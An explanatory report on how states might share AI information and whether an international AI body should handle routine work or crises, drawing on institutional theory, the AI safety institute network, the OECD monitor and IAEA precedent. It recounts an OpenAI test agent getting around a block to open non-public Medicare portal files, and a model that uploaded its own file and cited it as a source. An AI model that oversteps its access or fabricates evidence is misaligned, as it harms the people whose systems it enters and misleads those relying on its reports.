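# Sharing AI information between countries, and whether an international AI body should administer or respond to crises

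## The two choices and the theory they come from

States cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) through treaties, standards bodies, summits and direct contacts between governments. States that want to cooperate on AI risks must decide how to exchange information about AI systems and incidents, and what work an international AI body should do. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Political scientists have studied similar choices in trade, banking and arms control, and their theory of why states sometimes prefer formal organisations and sometimes informal ones is a starting point for studying these choices in AI.

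A 2026 case illustrates the issue. In June, as part of an internal test, the American company OpenAI had an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) research public spending on medicine. The statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, blocked the agent from some of the material. On 18 June the agent got around the block and opened non-public files. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency behind the portal, at a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report vulnerabilities. The agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security service, on 15 September.

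Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". The timing was the greater worry. For 54 days OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and the Australian government's own systems missed it too, a failure that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted investigated, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). After finding out, OpenAI took another 30 days to tell the government, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Albanese objected to the delay and to the use of a public mailbox.

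Suppose that officials in Washington had known of the intrusion in August. They could have telephoned their counterparts in Canberra and told no one else. They could also have warned a handful of close allies, or every government with a data portal that an agent might try to enter. If there had been an international body to take such reports, they could have reported the intrusion to it and let its staff work out who needed to know. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge. It includes the United Nations (UN), UNESCO, the G7, BRICS, the Council of Europe, technical standards bodies, the AI safety institutes and a series of summits. The description does not identify any of them as the place to report an incident.

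The hypothetical official chooses between collective sharing, in which information goes to all members of an arrangement under common rules, and closed sharing, in which whoever holds the information decides who receives it, usually one state or a small group. Governments designing a shared body also choose whether it should mainly do routine administration, such as setting standards and collecting reports, or crisis management, which means warning, coordinating and deciding under time pressure.

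Both choices assume that governments have information to share. In AI, the developer usually knows first, because it runs the systems and keeps the logs. Evaluators, the outside teams and government institutes that test models, learn next, and much of what they know depends on the access developers give them. Only a few governments have such institutes. Australia learned of an intrusion into its own server from the company whose agent had committed it. Shortening that 30-day delay would have taken a law or a stronger habit of reporting at the company, not just an agreement between states.

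### Formal and informal organisations

In *Cooperation under Autonomy*, the political scientists Vabulas and Snidal (2020) distinguish between formal and informal organisations. States create a formal organisation, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), by treaty and give it a permanent secretariat, a staff with a headquarters who prepare meetings and carry on the work between them. An informal organisation has neither a treaty nor a permanent secretariat, but high-level representatives of at least three states meet repeatedly, based on expectations that they have stated openly, for instance in a communiqué, but that are not legally binding. One example is the G20, a group of large economies whose rotating chair serves as a temporary secretariat.

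Many bodies fall between formal and informal. In the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, central banks and supervisors agree on standards for banks. Its conclusions have no legal force, which is typical of an informal organisation, but it has a permanent secretariat. *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, an early draft of Vabulas and Snidal's theory (2011), therefore treats it as an imperfect fit for the informal category. Bodies can also change over time. The same draft counts the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, as informal for its 47 years because it only borrowed a secretariat. Such conversions are rare. Of the 149 informal organisations in the 2020 dataset, 11 acquired both a treaty and a secretariat, which took more than 20 years on average. Vabulas and Snidal knew of no formal organisation that had become informal. On this record, an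 AI body that starts informally will probably stay informal for a long time.

Formal organisations can also exercise delegated authority, which means that states authorise them to act or decide on their behalf, as WTO members do when they let panels rule on their trade disputes. *Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker, 2024) distinguishes delegation from pooling, in which states decide together. Members of the G-groups can pool decisions without delegating anything, by agreeing on a course of action that each government carries out at home. This is attractive in a crisis because leaders can settle a matter among themselves, but no independent staff gathers the facts beforehand or checks afterwards who did what.

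Informal organisations have multiplied since the end of the Cold War, but estimates of the increase vary. *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, by Manulak and Snidal, reports an increase from 27 to over 140 since 1990, while formal organisations went only from 320 to 340. "Over 140" looks like a total of all informal organisations ever created, which overstates how many exist now. The 2020 dataset contains 149, which are all that its compilers could find since 1815. In 2017 only 94 of them were still running and purely informal; 19 had ended without a successor, and the other 36 had gained a treaty, a secretariat or both. E-International Relations, using an older count, gave a smaller rise, from 27 to 72 over three decades.

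Cheaper communication explains part of the trend. In 1866 the US Secretary of State, William Seward, sent a 780-word telegram to France that cost $19,540.50, three times his annual salary. Manulak and Snidal argue that at such prices it made sense for states to keep permanent missions in a few cities and concentrate technical expertise in secretariats there. Today heads of government can confer directly, and their health or transport ministries can work out the details with their counterparts abroad. Formal organisations still matter, but states rely on them less to communicate with each other.

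The choice also depends on subject matter. Security is the main business of 32 per cent of informal organisations but only 4 per cent of formal ones. Vabulas and Snidal attribute this to states' wish to protect their autonomy and keep parts of their deliberations confidential. Informal organisations are also smaller, with an average of 24 members against 37 for formal ones. If governments that regard advanced AI as a security matter follow this pattern, they would lean towards small informal groups.

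### Hard and soft law

The kind of rules states agree on varies independently of the kind of organisation they meet in. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence: Proposal for a Global Solution* (Erdélyi and Goldsmith, 2020) uses a definition of hard and soft law with three dimensions: how far a rule legally obliges states, how precise it is, and whether a third party has authority to interpret and implement it. Hard law is binding, is precise or can become so through later rulings, and gives a third party that authority. Soft law is weaker on at least one of these dimensions.

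WTO agreements are hard law, while the Basel Committee's standards are soft because national authorities choose whether to put them into effect. Soft rules can still be precise. The 35 states in the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal organisation, follow a common export policy for a tightly specified list of items, though none is legally obliged to. States could write a soft rule on AI incidents in the same way, specifying exactly which events to report and within how many hours.

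Hard law makes states' promises more credible, because breaking them has more serious consequences, and it saves states from renegotiating the same questions. But they give up freedom of action and accept rules that adapt slowly. States can agree on soft law more quickly, do not need to ratify it, and can revise it more easily when circumstances change. Its main weakness, according to Erdélyi and Goldsmith, is that it puts less pressure on states to comply.

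### The six trade-offs

The 2011 draft lists four advantages of informal organisations: states give up less autonomy, avoid binding commitments, control who gets information, and negotiate with less effort. The theory later gained two more, a small bureaucracy and the management of uncertainty during crises. Erdélyi and Goldsmith combined all six with earlier work on hard and soft law and applied them to AI. The table restates their trade-offs. A dagger (†) marks the three rows relevant to information sharing and the work of an AI body.

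| What states have to settle | Formal organisation, hard law | Informal organisation, soft law |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Binding promises | Arrangements that members can adjust |
| Authority | Members delegate some decisions and lose some sovereignty | Members keep their decisions to themselves |
| Control of information † | Collective: common rules for all members | Close: the holder keeps hold of it |
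| Cost of bargaining | Lower over the long term | Lower at the start |
| Size of administration † | Large central staff for complex work | As little as possible |
| Kind of work † | Routine problems | Crises and uncertainty |

These are claims about what states tend to prefer and why. They do not establish that an informal body would handle a crisis better than a formal one, and Erdélyi and Goldsmith do not test whether it would.

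For AI, they found considerations on both sides of most rows. Violations of an AI agreement would be hard to detect, which favoured binding commitments, but the technology was too new and the disagreements too wide for states to settle on any. Military uses made governments reluctant to delegate, although strong oversight would probably become necessary in the long run. The need to respond quickly favoured whatever was easiest to negotiate. They concluded that cooperation should start informally and might be formalised later.

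Their reasoning about information starts from compliance. States accept collective control when they want to expose violations and put peer pressure on the violator. They prefer close control when they want to avoid formal transparency rules, typically in a more homogeneous group. Erdélyi and Goldsmith expected states to keep close control of AI information at first and become more open once there is a treaty to verify. Their initial expectation was based on states' general caution about sharing information on highly consequential technologies. The Medicare case does not fit this reasoning well. A government that warned others of the intrusion would help them look for the same thing on their own servers, whether or not anyone had broken an agreement. Warning others is a separate reason to share information widely, and it can apply long before states have a treaty.

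In the row on administration, the choice depends on how complex the body's work is. Drafting and refining rules, coordinating many parties and settling disputes all require a substantial staff, while a new forum that is still working out its purpose and membership can manage with a very small one. A body that receives alerts may also need only a few people, but it needs them around the clock, which a chair that rotates between states can hardly guarantee.

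The last row groups uncertainty with crisis, but the two don't always occur together. When Erdélyi and Goldsmith apply it to AI, they argue entirely from uncertainty. The technology is new, complex and unpredictable, the members would be very different from one another, and states need time to find common ground, which a crisis does not allow. They discuss crises separately, under the cost of bargaining, where a light arrangement lets states act fast. Their case for an informal AI body therefore rests mostly on giving states time, and does not show that the body should mainly deal with emergencies.

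The table's columns pair collective sharing with routine work, and closed sharing with crisis work. Evidence from finance gives some support to the second pairing. In early August 2011, as markets fell, the G20 states held an unannounced conference call and published no agenda or minutes, according to a South Korean government account that Vabulas and Snidal cite. But Vabulas and Snidal also describe informal groups in a crisis as a complement to formal organisations. In their account, leaders reach agreement in the small group and then set the agenda for a body such as the International Monetary Fund, which has the staff and the procedures.

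Other examples combine features from different columns of the table. The Club de Berne, an informal forum for intelligence services that dates from 1971, combines closed sharing with recurrent meetings that don't depend on an emergency. The 2011 draft also acknowledges that informal organisations can be more open than formal ones, because regulators and outside participants can join the discussion more easily. Scholars also disagree about which kind of organisation keeps secrets better. Some favour formal organisations with strong capacities for handling information, but Vabulas and Snidal think the many informal groups on nuclear matters are evidence against that view. In an emergency, the most useful step may be to warn everyone who is exposed, which would combine collective sharing with crisis work. Past emergencies in nuclear safety, public health and finance, in which states had to decide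 whom to tell, provide a test of whether the pairing in the table holds.

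## What collective and closed sharing of AI information mean

Governments often promise to share information on AI without saying who will receive it or whether anyone has to send it. The answers to five questions show whether a sharing arrangement is collective or closed.

| Question | Collective sharing | Closed sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information? | Every member of the arrangement | Whoever the holder picks, usually one state or a small group |
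| Is sharing a duty or a favour? | A duty, under rules that apply to all members | A favour, which the holder can stop |
| What kind of information do they share? | Kinds that members agreed on beforehand | Whatever the holder selects each time |
| Who checks it? | A common staff or the other members | The recipient, as far as the holder allows |
| Who may pass it on? | Anyone whom the common rules permit | Anyone whom the holder permits |

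Few real arrangements fall entirely in one column, and it can be hard to tell a duty to share from a voluntary promise. In October 2026 OpenAI promised to alert affected agencies and organisations in Singapore immediately once it was confident that an incident had occurred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. It set no deadline. By its own account, OpenAI took 30 days to become confident after discovering the Medicare intrusion, and another delay of that length would not break this promise. A duty to notify doesn't leave the timing to whoever holds the information. It has a trigger (the stated condition that brings the duty into force) and usually a time limit.

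A result is difficult to check when the holder sends nothing else. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's AI safety institute on the website of the industry ministry, ISED, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 test questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, it could plausibly score anywhere from 74 to 89, so a second model that scored 87 is not necessarily better. A government that receives only the figure 83 cannot judge whether the difference is meaningful. It also needs to know what the questions were like, which settings the evaluators used and how they marked the answers. Sharing any of these details reveals more about the model or the test.

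Whether a recipient may pass information on can matter as much as who receives it first. If Australia is allowed to forward an American warning to its allies, a message to one government may soon reach ten. A ban on forwarding might keep the warning from ever reaching the Australian agencies that run the exposed servers.

### From publication to secrecy

States can publish AI information, share it with all members of an international body, share it with a small group or one other state, or not share it. An arrangement can combine several of these options. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) suggested a combination for the government institutes that test advanced AI models. All the institutes would exchange best practices for testing. They might share methods for evaluating national security risks only with institutes that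 have secure systems and whose countries already share intelligence. They could share much of the remaining information through informal contacts and bilateral agreements.

Publication reaches the most people, but it isn't necessarily collective sharing. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing cases in which its models behaved in unintended ways, and described six it had not reported before, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In one case, from October 2025, a model under test could not find the information it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and later tried to cite that file as a source. Anyone can now read about the case, but OpenAI wrote the disclosure framework itself and chose to publish the case 11 months after it happened.

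Sharing can also be compulsory when very few receive the information. Two states, for example, could require each other to report certain incidents within an hour, and neither would then be free to withhold a report. The number of recipients therefore doesn't reliably show whether the holder or a common rule decides what is shared.

### Sorting the information by kind

Much of the disagreement about sharing AI information comes from treating it as one thing. It includes at least six kinds:

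- model capabilities, meaning what a system can do;
- methods of evaluation, the tests that measure those capabilities;
- safety techniques, which make a system less likely to cause harm;
- vulnerabilities, such as a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards;
- incidents;
- security details, such as weak points in a developer's defences.

A government could reasonably publish its test standards and keep a developer's weak points to itself.

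Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposed a way to sort such information. Her question was what the British and American AI safety institutes should pass to the international network of institutes. Both countries are home to leading AI companies, which gives their institutes more direct access than most other members have. (The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.)

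She starts with information that would be useful to share because it would build agreement on risks, increase trust between countries or help other institutes do better work. Officials then ask whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information. If either is yes, the institute withholds it from the network for now, but might still give it to a trusted ally. If neither answer is a clear yes but officials are unsure about one or both, they decide case by case.

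Evaluation standards and definitions of an AI incident can be shared readily. Evaluation standards set out which models to test and how. Other institutes can use them to design better tests and interpret the results, and Thurnherr sees little risk in sharing them. Agreeing on how much damage counts as an incident, or on what it means for an AI system to "cause" one, would make an international reporting system easier to build later.

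**Two kinds of information are best shared case by case.** The first is detailed evaluation methods, including the actual test tasks and the techniques for drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities. Sharing these would let more institutes run the tests, but it could also help someone draw out those capabilities in order to use them. The second is the results of tests an institute ran before a model's release. Sharing these after release would add to trust and to common knowledge of what the best models can do, but the developer might still object, depending largely on how detailed the results are.

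**Withhold.** The same test results belong in this tier before release. A leak then could help commercial competitors or rival states, and companies might stop cooperating with the institute. Reports of cyber break-ins at major AI companies also belong here, because they can reveal weaknesses that help others steal a model. Thurnherr accepts that such reports would help other institutes prepare for misuse of a stolen model, and she leaves open sharing less detailed versions.

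The table applies her tiers to the six kinds of information. Some kinds fall into more than one tier.

| Kind | Example | Thurnherr's tier |
|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | Results of pre-release tests | Withhold before release, weigh afterwards |
| Methods of evaluation | Standards; full test tasks | Share standards, weigh detailed methods |
| Safety techniques | Early results of safety research | Weigh |
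| Vulnerabilities | A working jailbreak | No separate category |
| Incidents | A definition; an account of an intrusion | Share definitions; no category for accounts of harm |
| Security details | Reports of break-ins at AI companies | Withhold |

The Medicare intrusion falls into one of the gaps because it was an attack by a company's agent, not on the company, but her two tests can still be applied. A short warning that an agent had got round a block on a government data portal would probably pass both, since it contains no trade secrets and little that would help an attacker. A step-by-step account of the method might fail the second. An official could therefore send the warning to every government and the full account only to those able to use it for defence.

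The tiers reflect the position of countries that already hold the information. Thurnherr asks what is in the interest of the British and American institutes, so the risks she lists are mainly leaks and the loss of companies' trust. A country with no leading AI company but many exposed servers would give more weight to the harm of not being warned. She also expects the tiers to need frequent revision. For example, keeping companies' goodwill would matter less if governments gained the power to make them share information.

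The Canadian post starts from the opposite presumption, that evaluators should be as open as possible and justify what they withhold. ISED distinguishes the public from trusted actors such as governments, and from the developers whose systems are being tested. For a jailbreak, the developer and government institutes in the network could receive the method over a secure channel, while the public would get only a general description of the test. ISED thus considers the network suitable for quite sensitive material, whereas Thurnherr put detailed methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities in her middle tier. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, also uses three tiers for reporting tests of biological risks, out of concern that publicity about such misuse could encourage it.

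Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret, because developers may train later models on published questions, deliberately or not. A high score would then be weak evidence of how well a model handles new problems. ISED therefore recommends keeping a large share of the questions private, even those that would not help rivals or criminals.

### The network of institutes in 2026

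Nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The membership was the same in July 2026 and did not include China.

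Members of the network have no duty to share information. In their mission statement, in ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, they planned to share research and the results of domestic evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to each institute. Under that wording, membership gives Kenya no more right to unpublished American test results than China has as a non-member.

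Members mostly exchange methods. They had completed a first joint test by the launch, according to the *FACT SHEET* from NIST, the US standards agency. The third joint test concerned AI agents, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reported. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the UK led the part on cybersecurity, and the two published the findings. Joint tests partly answer the question of who checks, because institutes that run the same test can compare their results and look for the cause of any difference.

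The members also agreed on written guidance for outside evaluators, completed around the time of a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose tests, keep results comparable and find out what a model can do at its best. Anyone can read it, including governments outside the network.

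They have made less progress on a rule for sharing test results. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported agreement on eight points, including that evaluators should describe their methods openly enough for others to repeat the work. It listed what information to share, and what not to, as an open question. The Canadian post of July gives one member's answer. Members also represent their own countries in the network. CAISI intended to "advocate for U.S. interests" there, according to NIST (2026).

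In 2024 Adan and colleagues described the network as a gathering of separate bodies rather than a body in its own right, with no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions. They suggested that it might later act as a clearing house, collecting information and passing it on. They also proposed three levels of membership, in which core members would have access to everything in the common pool, associates to selected material, and observers such as companies to particular working groups. This would make sharing more collective among the core members, but it would also set limits in advance on what everyone else could see. Core members would still have access only to what the others had contributed.

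### The OECD's incident monitor and reporting framework

The OECD is a formal organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is a public website that lists events from around the world. The OECD calls an event an incident if an AI system led to harm, and a hazard if it plausibly could have. Harm includes injury, damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of rights.

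The OECD's monitor of AI incidents relies on news reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day and keep between ten and 30 (the OECD gives both figures). The OECD does not independently verify the articles. According to its *AI Incidents*, it started with news reports because many incidents never become public.

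This makes the monitor more useful for studying trends than for warning governments. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) used its data to compare how coverage of 14 themes, such as cyberattacks and child safety, rose and fell. But the monitor gives everyone equal access to information that journalists already have, so it could not have alerted anyone to the Medicare intrusion while only OpenAI knew of it.

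The OECD's reporting framework could help fill that gap. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 items for an incident report, which anyone could submit, from an affected user to the developer. Seven are mandatory:

- a title;
- a description;
- the AI system's part in the event;
- who is reporting;
- supporting material;
- the severity;
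- the type of harm.

The date, the country, the name of the system and the company behind it are all optional. This makes it easier for people with partial knowledge to report, but another government could be unable to tell whether it used the same system from a report with only the required information.

The framework is a common format that countries can use for voluntary or compulsory reporting, and they can add mandatory items of their own. It does not require states or companies to report anything, and it sets no deadline. Perset and colleagues designed it to complement national reporting rules and respect laws on privacy, intellectual property and security. Governments would have to create a duty to notify separately, but that duty could use this format so that they would not have to translate between incompatible reports.

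### An agreement between two institutes

The Canadian and British institutes signed a partnership in July 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, it provides $1 million for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The partnership resembles closed sharing in that the two governments chose each other, but its stated purpose is to fund research on safety techniques. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* describes how the British institute has also worked with its American and French counterparts on safety frameworks, research and staff exchanges. All four countries also belong to the network. Bilateral agreements can therefore add to a wider arrangement, and they don't always involve secrets.

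Agreements between a government and a company can be just as selective about the kind of information they cover. In October 2026 the developer Anthropic agreed with Singapore's government to hold technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. The Straits Times reported that the agreement did not give Singapore priority access to unreleased models.

### When an informal group is more open

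Vabulas and Snidal noted in an early draft of their theory that outsiders can often join informal groups more easily than formal ones. At the Seoul meeting, members of the network of institutes met alongside companies and civil society organisations. Those outsiders could question the institutes' methods in person, unlike a government that belonged to a formal body but skipped its technical meetings.

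The OECD's framework has a more mixed history. An informal expert group on AI incidents reviewed drafts at four meetings in 2024. Contributors to the paper included government officials and people from IBM, Microsoft, universities and campaign groups. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body within the OECD, then had to approve and "declassify" the text, which it did on 13 December 2024. The OECD published it in March 2025, so some company employees had worked on the framework months before the public could read it. Business, trade unions and civil society also took part in the formal process by commenting through recognised advisory bodies, a more regular role than being invited to an expert meeting.

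The hosts of an informal group usually decide how open it is. A company or campaign group that attends one meeting has no right to attend the next, and the hosts can ask it to leave before the members discuss a vulnerability. Outsiders may learn more from such a group than from a formal organisation, but they have no right to be warned when an incident occurs.

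## Arguments for collective sharing

A government that depends on closed sharing learns of a danger only if someone chooses to tell it. A common rule would instead give every member the information. The three main arguments for such a rule are that it would help states check whether others keep their promises, warn them of dangers that cross borders, and help governments that cannot test advanced models themselves.

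### Compliance

The argument from compliance has three premises:

1. States cannot easily see whether others are keeping a commitment on AI.
2. If states pool what they know, breaches come to light.
3. A state whose breach comes to light faces pressure to stop.

Two states might promise that, before any advanced model is released, its developers will test whether it could help someone make biological weapons. Neither state can tell from outside whether the other's developers ran the tests or what they found. When breaches go undetected, states that keep their promises lose out to those that don't and have less reason to go on cooperating. Pooling information helps when states hold different evidence, such as when one has a model's test results and another has a report from someone who worked on it.

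The third premise is open to doubt. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, which focuses on nuclear weapons, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations often weakens an international order. It shows states that violations are more common than they thought, and it makes the threat from the violator more vivid. A government that learned of three hidden breaches of an AI agreement might conclude that the agreement was failing and prepare to break it too. Carnegie and Carson argue that governments enforcing the rules understand this danger and so publicise violations selectively.

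Supporters of collective sharing can reply that if other states know the enforcer hides some breaches, they can no longer take the absence of bad news as a sign that everyone is complying. A common rule could instead give the violator a fixed period to correct the breach before all members hear of it. That would reduce the alarm without letting one government choose which breaches stay hidden. It would not help against a violator that does not intend to stop.

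### Why states withhold evidence

A more basic problem with the second premise is that states with evidence of a breach often keep it to themselves. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publishing this evidence would help other states act together against Pakistan, but the government withheld it.

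In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson explain a state's decision whether to reveal what it knows as a "disclosure dilemma". A state faces this dilemma when it would gain from disclosure, for instance because a rival would be punished, but others would respond by changing their behaviour in ways that harm the state. An intercepted telephone call can prove a violation, but once the transcript is public, the target stops using that line. If the evidence came from a person, that person may go to prison or die.

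During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States published its intelligence on Soviet missiles in Cuba. This cast doubt on Soviet promises and helped unite other countries behind the demand to remove the missiles. But a CIA memorandum of March 1963 warned that the Soviets had learned so much from the disclosure about how American intelligence worked that they would know which mistakes to avoid next time.

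Companies' secrets create the same dilemma, which matters more for AI because developers hold most of the information. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of unfairly subsidising its aircraft industry. According to a draft of the book by Carnegie and Carson, Canada held back much of the information that could have helped to clear it. A government defending an AI developer accused of skipping tests could be in the same position, because the test records might clear the developer but also reveal to competitors how its model works.

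Removing sensitive details seldom solves the problem, because states have reasons to lie about their rivals and themselves, and others may not believe an accusation without the evidence behind it.

Countries can share some information without a dilemma. Revealing it does little harm if the target of surveillance lacks the money or skill to adapt, or already knows how it is being watched. This is true of many facts about AI, including definitions of an incident and published evaluation standards.

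### How an organisation can protect evidence

Carnegie and Carson propose an option between silence and publication, in which a state or company gives the evidence only to an international organisation. The organisation's staff examine it, keep the details secret and share their conclusion widely. This requires a "confidentiality system", Carnegie and Carson's term for rules and equipment that limit who can see the material and prevent leaks. They compare such an organisation to a bank vault, whereas the usual comparison is to a conveyor belt that passes information to everyone.

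The tribunal for war crimes in the former Yugoslavia shows how protecting confidential material can encourage countries to share intelligence. When Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, Serbian leaders sent people back to remove and scatter the evidence. The United States had helped to set up and fund the tribunal but withheld intelligence linking leaders to the killings. The tribunal then adopted procedures to protect confidential material, including more closed hearings for witnesses. The United States shared important findings under these procedures, which helped prosecutors to indict Slobodan Milošević and other leaders.

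Protected disclosure is only partly collective in the sense used here, because all members receive the conclusion but only the staff see the evidence. Members therefore have to trust the staff's judgement. Carnegie and Carson estimate that almost half of international organisations have some procedure for handling sensitive information. The International Monetary Fund, for example, classifies sensitive banking documents at three levels. The treaty behind the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons requires it to protect what it learns about civil and military sites, and AI developers would ask for similar protection. The estimate does not show how many of these procedures persuade states to share more. The most detailed evidence on that comes from nuclear weapons.

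### Intelligence and the International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, it emerged that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from the agency's inspectors. The IAEA then began to supplement its own inspections with more information from others, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank. Most of this information was public, but some was not. National intelligence agencies can detect things that inspectors cannot, such as undeclared facilities. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, concluded that sharing intelligence is risky for both the agencies and the organisations that receive it, but critical to verifying arms control agreements.

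Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, studied a reform that strengthened the IAEA's ability to protect intelligence. They compiled new data on the intelligence that states disclosed to the agency and analysed it together with the full set of nuclear proliferation cases. Including all cases matters because studying only famous successes would make protection look more effective than it is. For the book as a whole, they also used interviews with officials and archival research.

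In the book chapter *Nuclear Proliferation*, Carnegie and Carson (2020) report that after the IAEA improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The first result answers the objection that states will not hand over sensitive facts, since better protection led them to hand over more, at least in this case. The second result is harder to interpret. States may have built fewer secret facilities because they expected the agency to find them, or they may have hidden the facilities better. The IAEA also changed in other ways after 1991, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of protecting intelligence.

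Carnegie and Carson themselves point out two drawbacks. The organisation becomes less transparent, since the public and most members cannot check the evidence. States that hold intelligence also gain influence, because they can report a rival's violations and stay silent about an ally's. Protection reduces the risks of sharing but doesn't oblige states to share. If an AI body depended on voluntary reports from the two or three governments that know most, its information about violations would reflect those governments' interests. A duty to report defined kinds of evidence would reduce this influence, though a government could still claim to have none.

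Shared information also has to stay protected. After a graph was leaked to the Associated Press, the Carnegie Endowment warned that the IAEA's technical and political credibility would suffer if it did not vet outside information rigorously and handle it carefully. An AI body would risk mishandling information and accepting forgeries from the start, since it would have no record of keeping secrets and little practice in recognising fakes.

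The IAEA is an imperfect guide to AI for three further reasons. First, its inspectors can follow up a tip by visiting a site and taking measurements, while the network of AI institutes has no inspectors. Second, a government cannot pass on what a developer has never told it, so an AI body might need to take confidential reports from companies as well as states. Third, protected disclosure suits accusations better than warnings. Staff can announce that a state has broken a rule without revealing how they know, but the people who run an exposed server may not know what to repair without the details that staff are keeping secret.

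### Warning

One argument for sharing information is that it can warn countries about harm from AI systems that their governments had no part in building or approving. This argument holds even if nobody has broken an agreement. Erdélyi and Goldsmith made a related point about regulation, that national policymakers have limited ability, and often limited willingness, to control the effects of their decisions abroad. They concluded that coordination should reach as far as those effects do.

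The second premise is that people who learn of a danger early can reduce the harm, for instance by searching their logs or disconnecting a system. The third is that whoever discovers the danger usually cannot tell who else is exposed. An agent that looks for public statistics in Australia one day may look for them in Brazil the next. American officials who knew of the Medicare intrusion would not have known every government portal with the same weakness. If they had warned only their allies, the agent could still have reached other countries. If all three premises hold, a warning should go to every member. Treaties on nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks already impose duties to notify based on similar reasoning.

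The main objection to sharing is that attackers can also learn from a warning. As more governments receive an account of how an AI agent got past a block, it becomes more likely that someone will leak it or use it. A state might also fear revealing how capable its companies' systems are, and in some models of technology races, such knowledge makes the race more dangerous.

Governments can avoid much of this risk by leaving out the method and sending only a short message, such as "Check your public data portals for automated access since June". But a warning without details may not persuade anyone to act, which is the same credibility problem Carnegie and Carson found with accusations.

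Whether recipients should believe a warning sent without evidence depends partly on who sends it. A government that reports a fault in its own company's system embarrasses itself, so it has little reason to invent one. A warning about a rival's system could be an attempt to harm the rival's sales, so recipients would want a shared staff to check the evidence. It also depends on what the warning asks recipients to do. A short message is enough to justify searching the logs, since a false alarm wastes only a few days of work. A request to shut down a hospital's computers should come with proof, because doing so could endanger patients. Countries therefore need less trust to share warnings than to share evidence, as long as the warnings ask for actions that would do little harm if the alarm were false.

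### Capacity

Most governments have to make decisions about models they cannot test. A health ministry may need to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and a central bank may need to know whether agents could help criminals defraud its customers. Testing an advanced model takes specialists, computing power and often access that only the developer can grant. Erdélyi and Goldsmith argue that regulators of complex fields generally lack the expertise and resources to act alone, and that AI's complexity and speed make both shortages worse.

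Sharing can help because people in many countries use the same models. If the British institute finds that a model produces instructions for breaking into a bank's network, the finding is relevant in other countries too. It makes little sense for every country to repeat the test, and most could not run it. Erdélyi and Goldsmith first proposed pooling expertise from governments, companies and universities in a new International Artificial Intelligence Organisation. They later considered giving the role to an existing body.

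Critics can reply that test results cannot replace expertise. A ministry without specialists may not notice that a test was too easy, or that its conditions differ from those in which local people use the model. An American test in English, for example, may be a poor guide to how a model responds to requests in Swahili. Governments with institutes also choose what to test, so governments without them would depend on their priorities as well as their honesty. The countries that pay for the testing might also resent giving everyone else the results for free.

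A weaker state is more dependent on its stronger partners if they can stop sharing whenever they like. Under a common rule, it at least knows what it will receive and can compare results from several institutes. Joint tests give its officials practice, and a common staff could run tests in the languages and settings that members request. Countries without institutes could contribute by reporting incidents that the developers' home governments would otherwise miss.

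The argument supports sharing test results, explanations of what they mean, and help with testing. It is a much weaker reason to share the most dangerous test tasks, because a government without the staff to run them would gain little and could still leak them.

### Letting an organisation decide

States could let an international organisation not only collect information but also set policy based on what they tell it. Awad and Riquelme (2024), in *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation*, used a formal model to study when states would want to do this. In the model, each state has private information about what it wants, such as how costly a common standard would be for its companies.

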